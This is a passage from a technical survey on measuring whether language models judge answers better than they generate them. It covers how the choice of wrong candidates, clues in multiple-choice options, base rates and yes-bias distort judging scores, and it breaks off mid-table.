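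Another possibility is that some of the "wrong" summaries were right. If the researchers changed two names in a long article and GPT-4's short summary mentioned neither, the summary would be true of the original article as well. This would happen more often with XSUM's long articles than with FaithDial's short extracts, which fits the larger drop on XSUM. But people could still pick out the reference summary, which they could not have done reliably if most of the alternatives had been equally good. West and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that the models make most of their mistakes when responses are long and difficult.

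Two more tests could separate these explanations. In one, GPT-4 would also write the correct summary from the unaltered article, so that all the candidates had the same author. In the other, a person would check every altered summary against the original article and discard any that were accurate.

The choice of wrong answers also matters for the paper's main claim. West and colleagues use the hard candidates for XSUM and FaithDial when they plot GPT-4 against people across all the tasks. With the easy ones, GPT-4 would have scored 100% on XSUM, so the dataset could not have counted as a case where models judge worse than people. GPT-4's score is now mainly of historical interest, but a newer model's score on the same summaries would be open to the same explanations.

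### The same reversal with images

West and colleagues ran a parallel test on images. Its results are easier to interpret because they report the easy and hard results separately for each set of prompts. The image generator Midjourney drew the pictures. CLIP and OpenCLIP, models that score how well a picture matches a caption, then had to choose the better match from two pictures. An easy wrong picture was a successful one drawn for a different caption. A hard one was a picture that Midjourney had drawn for the same caption but with a mistake that people could identify. Guessing scores 50% in both cases.

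These are the results for the largest OpenCLIP model, next to the share of captions for which Midjourney succeeded:

| Source of captions | Midjourney's success | Selection, hard | Selection, easy | Selection, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 85.0% | 63.5% | 100% | 81.7% |
| PaintSkill | 80.4% | 70.8% | 99.7% | 85.3% |
| T2I-CompBench | 71.2% | 69.0% | 100% | 84.5% |
| DrawBench | 62.6% | 69.1% | 100% | 84.5% |

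The overall score in each row is the plain average of the hard and easy scores. With the easy pictures alone, selection is ahead of generation on all four sets. With the hard pictures alone, it is behind on three of them. The overall scores put it ahead on three, but a different mix of easy and hard pictures would have given a different count. (The comparison is also between two different models, so it does not measure a gap within one model. And with only 42 to 100 hard pairs per set, the 2-point difference on T2I-CompBench means nothing.)

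People scored between 86% and 100% on the hard pictures. Part of their lead over models may come from how West and colleagues chose the pictures. They kept only the wrong pictures on which three crowd workers agreed. This removed pictures that confuse people but not those that confuse models, so the remaining set favours people. The filter is still useful, because without it some of the "wrong" pictures might have been acceptable.

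### Songs from the week before

A wrong answer can also be hard because it was true at a different time. Davidson and colleagues tested this with the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs in the United States. They gave a model a statement that a certain song held a certain rank in a certain week, and replaced the correct song with either a random song from the top 10 or a song that held the same rank one, three or five weeks earlier or later. All of these songs were popular at some time, and the statement has the same form in each case.

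GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both rejected songs from neighbouring weeks less often than random top-10 songs. The difference was largest for songs one week away and shrank towards five weeks. For Gemini, it was about the same for earlier and later weeks, but GPT 5.4 had more trouble rejecting songs from earlier weeks.

Davidson and colleagues estimated the size of the effect with a logistic regression, a standard method for modelling yes-or-no outcomes. They used 14,950 verdicts per model and accounted for the year of the chart and the distance in weeks. Using a song of the same rank lowered the logarithm of the odds of rejection by 0.54 for GPT 5.4 and 0.47 for Gemini 3 Flash, so the odds fell by about 42% and 37%. For example, a model that rejects 80% of random songs (odds of 4 to 1) would reject about 70% of same-rank songs, and its balanced accuracy would be 5 points lower.

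A training experiment in the same paper suggests a possible cause of this confusion. Davidson and colleagues trained small open models on a set of invented facts, then on sentences that gave each fact a new answer. The models soon stopped producing the old answers but still judged them correct, along with the new ones. A test that uses the old answer as the wrong candidate will give such a model a much lower rejection rate than a test that uses an answer it has never seen. Billboard rankings change every week, so a model trained on years of charts may have learned many answers that were once right. The frontier models' training data is not public, so this explanation remains a plausible guess for them.

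The chart test also shows why near misses need checking. A song can hold the same rank for several weeks, so the song from the week before may be the correct answer. The test is valid only if the two weeks have different songs at that rank.

### Stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch

All of these wrong answers except the hard pictures were built or selected by a fixed procedure. When the candidates come from models trying to solve a problem, how hard they are to judge depends on which model wrote them. Zhou and colleagues measured this in the most thorough study of the question so far. They had fifteen models, from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to GPT-4o, judge one another's answers and their own. The problems included 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 exam questions across many subjects and 901 natural-language reasoning problems. Each model answered each problem 64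 times, for a total of more than four million responses.

A simple comparison of these answers would have been misleading, partly because a weak model gets most hard problems wrong nearly every time, so a random sample of its answers would contain few correct ones to judge. Zhou and colleagues therefore gave the judge eight answers to each problem, four correct and four wrong where possible.

Second, strong models fail mainly on hard problems, while weak models fail on easy ones too. A judge might therefore catch fewer of the strong models' errors just because those errors came from harder problems. To rule this out, the rejection rate was calculated only on problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once, and the acceptance rate only on problems that every generator had answered correctly at least once.

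With the problems held fixed, the rejection rate still fell steeply as the generator improved. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the judges showed the same pattern in all three subject areas, and it persisted when the researchers changed the wording of the judging prompt. The acceptance rate changed far less. It was mostly above 70% and rose slightly with stronger generators. (Correct answers that the grader had marked wrong could account for some of the fall in rejection, as the last section explained.)

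One of their examples shows how this happens. Two people each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the question is how likely it is that the sum is even. The sum is even if both pick 2 or both pick an odd prime, so the answer is 1/36 + 25/36, or 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, but then added in the odd-sum case and concluded that the sum was certain to be even. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction, calculated 13/18 and rejected the answer. GPT-4o left out the case where both people pick 2, but the rest of its reasoning was consistent with that omission. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this answer, although it had solved the same problem correctly when judging Llama-3.1-8B's answer.

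To check whether the example was typical, Zhou and colleagues had a separate language model look for surface errors, such as self-contradictions, in the generators' solutions. Stronger generators made these errors less often. So the judge's low score on strong generators does not necessarily mean that it lacks the knowledge to do better. It may work the problem out when it sees a contradiction but not when the solution looks tidy.

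The effect on a measured gap can be large. Suppose a model has Qwen2.5-72B's two rejection rates, accepts 95% of correct answers, and solves 75% of problems itself. Its balanced accuracy is 81.5% when tested on the weak model's errors, a gap of +6.5 points, and 56% when tested on the strong model's errors, a gap of −19 points.

The rejection rate also affects how useful the verdicts are. If a generator is right 80% of the time, keeping only the answers that this judge accepts raises accuracy to about 92% with the higher rejection rate, but only to about 82% with the lower one. This difference in how much filtering helps is real, but it leads to a measurement error when a researcher tests a judge on one model's mistakes and draws conclusions about how well it judges another's.

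Strong generators also make judges look more alike. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as judges and found that the gap between their accuracy gains shrank as the generator got stronger, because both missed most of a strong generator's errors. A researcher who tested them only on strong generators could wrongly conclude that they are equally good judges in general.

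Newer models still show large differences on difficult errors. Pandit and colleagues collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions. Expert annotators spent over 500 hours marking each of the 1,860 steps. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were entirely correct.

They report balanced accuracy and the harmonic mean of the acceptance and rejection rates, from which both rates can be calculated. GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 56%, accepting about 98% of the correct steps but rejecting only about 14% of the wrong ones. GPT-5 accepted about 94% of the correct steps and rejected about 79% of the wrong ones. GPT-5 had written some of the solutions itself, so its rates reflect both the difficulty of the errors and any tendency to treat its own work differently.

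Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained specifically to check mathematical steps, scored 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench, an older test, and 37.3 on Hard2Verify. The drop doesn't isolate the effect of subtler errors, because Hard2Verify also has harder problems, mostly without a short final answer, and stricter marking, which counts a step as wrong if it lacks enough justification. The experiment by Zhou and colleagues is better evidence for that effect because it compares answers to the same problems.

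### Hard problems are not the same as hard errors

Zhou and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by the average success rate of all the generators on it. They found that for ordinary models, difficulty mainly affects the acceptance rate. As problems got easier, judges accepted more of the correct answers, but their rejection rate for wrong answers showed no consistent trend.

The reason seems to be that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare the results. On a hard problem, the judge's own answer is more likely to be wrong, and it then rejects a correct candidate answer because the two don't match. In one case, the question was how likely two bags of coloured balls are to have the same contents after two random exchanges. The candidate answer, 1/3, was correct. GPT-4o, as the judge, acknowledged that two of the six balls would work, but then decided the answer should be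 1/5 and rejected the candidate answer. In 39.1% of wrongful rejections on the hardest problems, the judge's own solution contained a mistake.

This habit can push a judge below chance. Suppose a question has three options and the judge always settles on a wrong one. It then accepts none of the correct candidates. It rejects only about 50% of the wrong ones, because the other half match its own choice. Its balanced accuracy is therefore about 25%. Zhou and colleagues explain the below-chance scores they saw on hard language problems this way. With ten options, the same judge would reject most wrong candidates because they would rarely match its choice.

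Models that reason at length before answering are a partial exception. Zhou and colleagues tested the "thinking" versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and on easier problems both caught more errors and accepted more correct answers. But they too rejected fewer errors when the generator was stronger, so extra reasoning did not remove the need to control for which model wrote the wrong answers.

If balanced accuracy is lower on a new benchmark, the problems may be harder, the errors may be subtler, or both. Reporting the acceptance and rejection rates separately gives a first indication of which it is, though with a reasoning model either cause could lower the rejection rate.

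### Choosing wrong answers for a comparison

The best source of wrong answers depends on what the judging score is for. If it is meant to measure whether a model can filter its own output, the wrong candidates should be the model's own mistakes, sampled under the same conditions as the answers used for the generation score. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* argues for this on the grounds that a judge can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the ones its generator tends to make. If the score is meant to measure whether people can rely on a model to check claims they have heard elsewhere, the wrong candidates should instead be things people might plausibly believe, such as London or last week's song.

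Judges are hard to compare when each is tested on its own mistakes, because each assesses different answers. A stronger model's errors are subtler, so it may score lower than a weaker model even if it is the better judge. This can be solved by collecting wrong answers from several generators and having every judge assess all of them. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, does this with fixed sets of wrong answers from six generators. Its statistical model separately estimates how lenient each judge is, how convincing each generator's errors are, and any extra leniency a judge shows towards its own errors, which a later section covers.

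The generation score also has to come from the same problems as the judging score. Suppose a model always solves 70 out of 100 problems and solves the other 30 half the time. Its generation accuracy is 85%, but all of its wrong answers come from the 30 harder problems, where its accuracy is 50%. If its rejection rate is measured on those 30 problems, the resulting judging score and the 85% come from different sets of problems. A researcher can avoid this mismatch by computing both scores on the 30 problems and reporting the 85% separately to show how much of the benchmark the comparison leaves out.

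A judge's rejection rate varies with the difficulty of the wrong answers, so it is better to report the rate at several levels of difficulty than for a single set of answers. The levels must not depend on the judge being tested. If the "hard" errors are defined as the ones this judge accepted, its rejection rate on them will always be zero. Difficulty is better measured by the distance from the correct value, the number of weeks between two charts, the strength of the generator, or the share of other judges that accept the answer.

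A curve also makes it possible to say how hard the errors must be before the sign of the gap changes. Balanced accuracy equals generation accuracy when

$$\mathrm{TNR}=2G-\mathrm{TPR}.$$

For the judge of capital cities, with $G$ at 80% and an acceptance rate of 90%, the threshold is a rejection rate of 70%. The gap is positive when the judge rejects more than 70% of the wrong answers and negative when it rejects fewer. If a model's rejection rate stays above its threshold even for the hardest realistic errors, the choice of wrong answers cannot explain why the model appears better at judging. If the rejection rate crosses the threshold as the errors get harder, the result to report is the crossing point, because whether the model is better or worse at judging depends on how hard the wrong answers are.

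Finally, people should check that the candidates treated as wrong really are wrong. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study that made deliberately faulty labels from a model's supposedly wrong answers and found that 16.4% of those answers were correct.

The hardest candidates need this check most, especially if the researcher picked them because other judges accept them. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 supposedly wrong answers are actually correct, and that the other judges accept 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. They will accept about 238 of the 1,000, and about 48 of those will be correct. Mislabelled answers therefore make up 5% of the full set but 20% of the "hard" subset. If the budget covers human checks of only some candidates, the checks should start with that subset.

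## Clues in answer options that replace knowledge

Wrong options that closely resemble the right one can still reveal it. In the earlier selection test for 47 × 86, the options were 4,042, 3,942, 4,142 and 4,032. Taking the most common digit in each position gives the correct answer, 4,042, because each wrong option is a small alteration of it. A model could find the answer this way without multiplying or even seeing the question. Its selection score would then overstate its ability to check arithmetic, and the error would carry over to any gap computed from that score.

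### How options reveal the answer

One common clue is an option that doesn't belong with the others. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) describes a school question asking which object best demonstrates an exothermic reaction, one that releases heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. When Gemini 2.5 Pro saw only the options, it correctly chose the car engine, reasoning that the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

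Formatting and length can have the same effect. In one MMLU-Pro question that Chandak and colleagues found, nine of the ten options are amounts in joules per kelvin and the correct one is just "0". In another, the correct option lists six parts of a cell and every other option lists three. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is correct in 42% of the questions in WMDP-Bio, a four-option test of hazardous biology knowledge. Options such as "All of the above" are also usually correct in that test, and a small model, Gemma 2B, tended to choose them whatever the other options were.

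Style becomes a clue when the correct and wrong options have different authors. In HellaSwag, a test of choosing how an everyday scene continues, people wrote the correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave Llama 2 70B only the four endings, and it picked the right one 58.5% of the time. They also had models judge each option separately, still without the question. On MMLU and ARC, a set of school science questions, models did worse this way than when they saw all the options together, so some of the clues lay in how the options compare. On HellaSwag, two of the three models did better with single endings, which suggests that individual endings contain clues.

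### Picking from a list and producing an answer

Chandak and colleagues formalize the difference between generating an answer and choosing one. Let $\mathcal{A}_Q$ be the set of all correct answers to a question $Q$. A generator receives $Q$ and has to produce any member of $\mathcal{A}_Q$. In a multiple-choice test, the model receives $Q$, one correct answer $a$ and several wrong ones $w_1,\dots,w_n$, and has to return $a$. Any rule that separates $a$ from those particular wrong answers is enough to do this. For example, the rule could be to pick the only option without a unit, which would not help a generator produce a correct answer.

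Judging answers one at a time is harder than picking from a list. A perfect judge of single answers could solve any multiple-choice question by checking each option. But a model that always picks the best option in a list may fail to identify a wrong answer shown alone.

Whether generating an answer is harder than judging one depends partly on how many answers are correct. If only one is correct, a perfect generator can judge any candidate by producing the answer and comparing the two, but a perfect judge that has to find the answer by trial and error could need very many attempts. If it guesses at random from a finite set $\mathcal{S}$ of possible answers, of which the subset $\mathcal{A}_Q$ is correct, it needs $|\mathcal{S}|/|\mathcal{A}_Q|$ attempts on average. Generation therefore gets easier as the share of correct answers grows, and can even become easier than judging. For example,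 it is easy to draw two networks with different structures by giving one of them an extra link, but it can be hard to tell whether two large networks have the same structure.

### Training a model on the options alone

To measure how much the answer options alone reveal about the correct answer, Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. They used each benchmark's training questions if it had any, and otherwise half of its test questions. They then measured the model's accuracy on questions it had not trained on.

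The last column below puts benchmarks with different numbers of options on one scale. The formula, from *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025), is $(kA-1)/(k-1)$, where $k$ is the number of options and $A$ is accuracy. It gives 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score.

| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from options alone | Accuracy above chance, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
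| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 0.66 |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 0.83 |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 0.91 |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 0.19 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 0.34 |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 0.27 |

TruthfulQA v2 and GoldenSwag both try to repair older benchmarks. TruthfulQA v2 has only one wrong option per question because the original, which asks about popular misconceptions, had a strong odd-one-out pattern. The two remaining options still differed enough for the trained model to reach 83%. GoldenSwag is a cleaned subset of HellaSwag, and models prompted with only the options do worse on it than on HellaSwag. After training, though, the option-only score was higher on GoldenSwag. Prompting alone can therefore miss clues that a model can learn through training.

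MMLU-Pro has ten answer options per question instead of MMLU's four, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong ones. This lowers the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 10%, but only if the guesser can't rule out any options. If the trained model recognised all six additions as machine-written, it would be choosing among the original four, with the same clues that gave 39% on MMLU. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, which is close to that. But the match may be partly a coincidence, because MMLU-Pro also leaves out the easier MMLU questions, and nobody has shown which clues the model used.

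Results from prompted models give some support to this explanation. Raman and colleagues gave models the options without training them on any, and nearly all did worse relative to chance on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, the reverse of the order in the table. Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro before training. It seems a model has to learn what the added options look like before it can make full use of them.

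Some of the added options are also flawed. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) used language models to check benchmarks against rules for writing exam questions. The share of questions with an implausible wrong option rose from 7% in MMLU to 17% in MMLU-Pro, and the share with a "wrong" option that is correct rose from 10% to 22%. In one question about how much an atomic number changes, the reference answer is "zero" and an added wrong option is "does not change". Implausible options make the right answer easier to pick, while a second correct option lowers the scores of models that know the answer. A lower score on MMLU-Pro therefore does not mean that its options contain fewer clues.

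### The same questions in three formats

Chandak and colleagues also compared multiple choice, option-by-option verification and free generation, using Qwen3 models of several sizes on MMLU-Pro and Qwen2.5 models on the hardest MATH problems. They scored verification by the same all-or-nothing rule as in their grading test, so a model got no credit for a question if it misjudged any option.

On both benchmarks, multiple-choice scores were far above generation and verification scores, which were close together, although smaller models were somewhat worse at verification. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters already looked close to the maximum score on multiple choice, while even the largest model, with 32 billion, generated correct answers only about 60% of the time. So whether these models appear much better at judging than at generating depends on the judging task.

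The closeness of verification and generation partly reflects the strict scoring rule. If the verdicts on $k$ options were independent, the verification score would be

$$V=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\mathrm{TNR}^{\,k-1}.$$

With ten options, both rates at 95% and independent verdicts, $V$ is about 60%. A model that also generates correct answers 60% of the time would have no gap by this measure, but a 35-point gap by balanced accuracy. This is only an illustration, because real verdicts on one question are unlikely to be independent. Still, the result is compatible with a judge that gets nearly all its individual verdicts right.

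Multiple-choice options can also help a model when they contain no clue on their own. If a model multiplies 47 by 86 and wrongly gets 3,952, it can notice that this number is not among the options and try again. Chandak and colleagues observed that models usually worked out an answer first, then tried again or examined each option if their answer was missing. A test that shows only the options, without the question, would not detect this advantage.

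Raman and colleagues measured the combined effect with 27 models and 15 benchmarks. Models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they could see the options while reasoning than when they had to write the answer. Nearly every model still did better with options after the researchers raised its free-answer score to include a random guess on each question it got wrong. Choosing the option nearest to a miscalculated answer explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model succeeded with options and failed without them. But the researchers graded the free answers with fixed rules, which often mark correct answers wrong, so some of the difference may be grading error.

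### Whether models use the clues

A model that can answer from the options alone may not do so when it also sees the question. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024) tests this with pairs of questions that have the same two options but different correct answers. For example, both questions might offer "the sun" and "the rain", with "the sun" correct for one and "the rain" for the other. A model that ignores the question and picks the same option both times gets exactly one of the pair right.

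Six commonsense benchmarks contained 820 suitable questions, found by looking for pairs in which each question's correct answer was a wrong option for the other. If some models owed their high rank to clues, those models should have ranked lower on this set. But the ranking of twelve models barely changed. Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.88 with five worked examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten.

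This is good evidence that clues did not determine the ranking, but a gap depends on the scores themselves. If clues had added ten points to every model's score, the ranking would have stayed the same, but every gap would have been ten points too large. The models were also older and did not reason at length, and reasoning models may use the options differently.

Subtracting the option-only score from the multiple-choice score doesn't correct for clues in the options, as Balepur and Rudinger point out. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of ten-option questions and guesses on the rest, for a score of 64%. If clues let it get 41% of the rest right, it scores about 76%, a gain of 12 points. Subtracting an option-only score of 41% would leave 35%, far below the 60% the model knows. If the model ignores the clues, they add nothing to its score.

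The trained model's score is a lower bound on how well the best possible method could do without the question, since a better classifier might find more clues. It does not bound how many points a particular model gains from them. Even as a measure of the benchmark, the score needs careful interpretation, because some "clues" require knowledge of the subject. In the study with the car engine, Balepur and colleagues found that GPT-5 answered 55.7% of ARC questions correctly from the options alone. They also read 180 explanations by three other models. In many of these, the model tried to guess the missing question, and its guess matched the real question 83% of the time when its final answer was correct, compared with 9% when the answer was wrong. A model's explanation may not reflect how it chose its answer, though these explanations passed several checks for consistency with the answers.

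The *BenchMarker* audit therefore counts a question as having a shortcut only if models answer it from the options without also inferring the question. On TruthfulQA, this criterion reduced the share of questions with shortcuts from 83% to 6%. The 6% figure is probably too low, because Balepur and colleagues also found 47% of the benchmark's questions online, so a model that appears to infer a question may be remembering it.

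### Removing the clues

The simplest control is to report an option-only score next to the multiple-choice score for the same questions. It helps to report this score for both a trained classifier and the judge under test, prompted without the question. The classifier's score shows what clues the options contain, and the judge's score gives an idea of which clues the judge can already use.

A researcher can also remove the questions that models answer correctly from the options alone. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed the 405 WMDP-Bio questions (about 32%) that three models all answered correctly this way, which left 868. Requiring all three to be correct means that few questions are removed because of lucky guesses, since independent guessing among four options would remove only about 20 of the 1,273. But the models were only prompted to answer from the options, not trained to do so, so GoldenSwag's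 problem may remain. The researcher also has to recompute the generation score on the remaining questions.

Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, make elimination harder without writing new options. They combine the options of several questions about the same text into one list and have the model assign an answer to each question. On QuALITY, a reading test, they first removed questions that models could answer without the passage, then grouped the rest in fives, with 20 options per group. Accuracy fell only from 95.5% to 92.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but from 70.4% to 46.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. When they replaced the wrong options in the list with answers to unrelated questions, every text model did at least as well as on ordinary multiple choice, so the length of the list did not cause the drop.

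These results suggest that ordinary multiple choice inflates the judging scores of weak models most. However, pooling also adds new plausible wrong answers, so the loss of clues doesn't explain all of the drop. Pooling also doesn't remove clues of style, so if correct answers have a recognisable style, a model can still narrow the 20 options to five.

Raman and colleagues had a model reason and answer before they showed it the options, to stop it from reworking its answer to fit them. They consider multiple choice a good proxy for free answers when the model does all its reasoning before it sees the options. This works best if the model then has to choose immediately, which many reasoning models cannot do.

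Showing candidates one at a time prevents a model from using the odd one out or feedback from the list, but it leaves clues within a single candidate, as in HellaSwag. The correct and wrong candidates should therefore come from the same source, such as one model's sampled answers sorted by a grader. For short answers, a researcher can check for remaining clues by training a classifier on the candidates without their questions. If its balanced accuracy on new candidates is well above 50%, clues remain.

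## Chance levels, base rates and the tendency to say yes

A model can still score above zero by guessing on a test that contains no clues to the right answers. Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of problems and then judges its own answers. If it calls every answer incorrect, 70% of its verdicts are right. Its judging score is 40 percentage points higher than its generation score, even though it could have given the same verdicts without reading the answers.

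### What a guesser scores

Let $p$ be the model's generation accuracy, which is also the base rate when the model judges its own answers. A judge that accepts a share $a$ of the answers at random gives the right verdict on a share

$$pa+(1-p)(1-a)=(1-p)+a(2p-1).$$

This is a straight line in $a$, so its highest point is at one end. If $p$ is below 50%, the best strategy is to reject everything, which scores $1-p$. If $p$ is above 50%, the best strategy is to accept everything, which scores $p$. The highest score without any ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is therefore $\max(p,1-p)$, and the apparent gap is

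$$\max(p,1-p)-p=\max(0,\,1-2p).$$

The best guesser shows no gap when the model solves more than half the problems. Below that, the guesser's gap grows as the model gets worse, reaching 80 points for a model that solves 10%. A large gap on a hard benchmark is therefore weak evidence of judging ability until someone compares it with the guesser's gap.

Showing the judge equal numbers of correct and wrong candidates helps only partly. It fixes the guesser's score at 50%, but a guesser still beats any generator that solves fewer than half the problems. The model that solves 30% would show a gap of 20 points. (Selection from a pool has a different chance level, which a later section covers.)

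### Scores that move with the base rate

Every score for binary verdicts comes from four counts, which together form a *confusion matrix*:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct candidate | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Wrong candidate | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

The acceptance rate is TP/(TP+FN), and the rejection rate is TN/(TN+FP). Each uses only one row of the table, so adding more correct candidates of the same kind changes neither rate. A judge that accepts a share $a$ of candidates at random has an acceptance rate of $a$ and a rejection rate of $1-a$, so its balanced accuracy is 50% whatever $a$ is.

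Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend balanced accuracy for comparing judges. They derive it from Youden's $J$, a statistic from medical testing:

$$J=\mathrm{TPR}+\mathrm{TNR}-1=2\times\text{balanced accuracy}-1 .$$

$J$ is 0 for a guesser and 1 for a perfect judge. A grader's errors also multiply the difference between two scores by $J$. For example, a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.6, so it shrinks a 10-point difference between two models to 6 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the same two rates to show that this judge overstates a model's accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the true figure is higher. A grader's yes-bias can therefore distort the generation score too, by an amount that depends on how good the generator is.

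Precision, TP/(TP+FP), uses counts from both rows of the table, so it changes with the base rate. F1 also changes with the base rate. It combines precision with the acceptance rate as 2TP/(2TP+FP+FN) and leaves out the true negatives. Collot and colleagues describe two judges that look for rule violations in 1,000 responses, of which 83 are violations. A "positive" here is a violation that the judge flags. The half-and-half figures below apply the same judges' error rates to a set with equal numbers of violations and harmless responses.

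| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of violations flagged | 76% | 57% |
| Share of harmless responses passed | 85% | 92% |
| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 75% |
| Precision with 8.3% violations | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| F1 with 8.3% violations | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Precision with 50% violations | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| F1 with 50% violations | 0.80 | 0.69 |

B has a slightly higher F1 on the first set and A has a much higher F1 on the second, although neither judge has changed. At a base rate of $b$, a judge that accepts everything has an F1 of $2b/(1+b)$, which is 95% when $b$ is 90% and 46% when $b$ is 30%. The *verifier gain* from the first section avoids the worst of this problem because it subtracts $b$ from the judge's precision. A guesser's precision equals $b$, so its gain is zero.

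Another common correction is Cohen's $\kappa$, which, like Scott's $\pi$, removes the agreement expected by chance. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares 21 judges and finds that on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chat responses, raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than $\kappa$ for every judge. It recommends a chance correction by default. Collot and colleagues object that $\kappa$ depends on the base rate. It equals $J$ when half the candidates are correct, but shrinks as one class becomes rare. A judge that accepts 93% of correct candidates and rejects 50% of wrong ones has a $\kappa$ of 0.43 when half the candidates are correct and 0.18 when 98% are. So $\kappa$ shows that raw agreement is inflated, but it is a poor basis for comparing gaps between benchmarks.

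### Ability and willingness to accept

Balanced accuracy exposes a judge that always says yes, but a milder yes-bias can still change it. Signal detection theory, a standard framework in the study of perception, treats ability and bias as separate quantities. It assumes that each candidate gives the judge some amount of evidence that the candidate is correct, and that the judge accepts when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Correct candidates give more evidence on average, but the two distributions overlap. *Sensitivity*, $d'$, is the distance between their means in standard deviations. The *criterion*, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the usual formulas:

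$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\big(z(H)+z(F)\big).$$

For a judge of answers, $H$ is the acceptance rate and $F$ is the share of wrong candidates accepted, $1-\mathrm{TNR}$. The function $z$ turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A negative $c$ indicates a bias towards saying yes.

Here are two judges with the same sensitivity:

| | Neutral judge | Lenient judge |
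|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity $d'$ | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Criterion $c$ | 0 | −0.75 |
| Acceptance rate | 77% | 93% |
| Rejection rate | 77% | 50% |
| Balanced accuracy | 77% | 72% |
| Right verdicts when 10% of candidates are correct | 77% | 54% |
| Right verdicts when 90% of candidates are correct | 77% | 89% |

The lenient judge looks much worse than the neutral one on one set of candidates and much better on another. Its balanced accuracy is 5 points lower whichever set is used. If both models solve 75% of the problems, balanced accuracy minus solve rate is about +2 points for the neutral model and −3 for the lenient one, even though both distinguish right answers from wrong ones equally well.

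The *area under the ROC curve* (AUC) does not depend on the threshold. The ROC curve plots the share of correct candidates accepted against the share of wrong ones accepted as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a judge gives three correct answers scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three wrong answers 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The correct answer scores higher in 8 of the 9 pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. Both judges in the table have an AUC of 0.86.

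AUC needs a graded score for each candidate, whereas $J$ needs only verdicts. The formulas above for $d'$ assume that the evidence for correct and wrong candidates is normally distributed with equal variance. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version for unequal variances, which requires verdicts at several thresholds, and notes that AUC needs no assumption about the shape of the distributions.

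AUC and $d'$ suit questions about how much information the model has about correctness. Balanced accuracy or the two separate rates better describe what a person gets from a single verdict, because that verdict also depends on the threshold the model actually uses.

### One result, three gaps

Even with balanced accuracy, a guesser gets 50% for judging and almost nothing for generating. Davidson and colleagues therefore propose subtracting the guesser's score. They write $\alpha$ for the probability that a user proposes a wrong answer, and define

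$$U_V=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{TPR}+\alpha\,\mathrm{TNR},\qquad U_V'=U_V-\max(\alpha,1-\alpha).$$

The term they subtract is the guesser's best score from the start of this section. At $\alpha=0.5$, $U_V$ is the balanced accuracy.

They report results for GPT 5.4, at low reasoning effort, on the final scores of NBA basketball games from around 2013. The model produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of the true scores and rejected 88% of the altered ones, so its balanced accuracy was 84%. There are at least three ways to turn this into a gap:

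- The raw gap is 84 − 50 = +34 points.
- Subtracting chance leaves 34 points for judging, and the gap is 34 − 50 = −16.
- Rescaling the judging score so that a guesser gets 0 and a perfect judge gets 100 gives (84 − 50)/(100 − 50), or 68%, and a gap of +18. The rescaled score is the same as $J$.

Generation needs no correction because the chance of guessing an exact final score is close to zero.

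Sampling error doesn't explain why the three results disagree. Davidson and colleagues give margins of 5 to 7 points on each rate. If the errors are independent, the margin is about 8 points for the first two gaps and 10 for the third, so none of the three ranges includes zero. More games would narrow these margins but wouldn't settle the sign.

The corrections differ in what they treat as equal, as some extreme cases show:

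| Model | Raw gap | After subtracting chance | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
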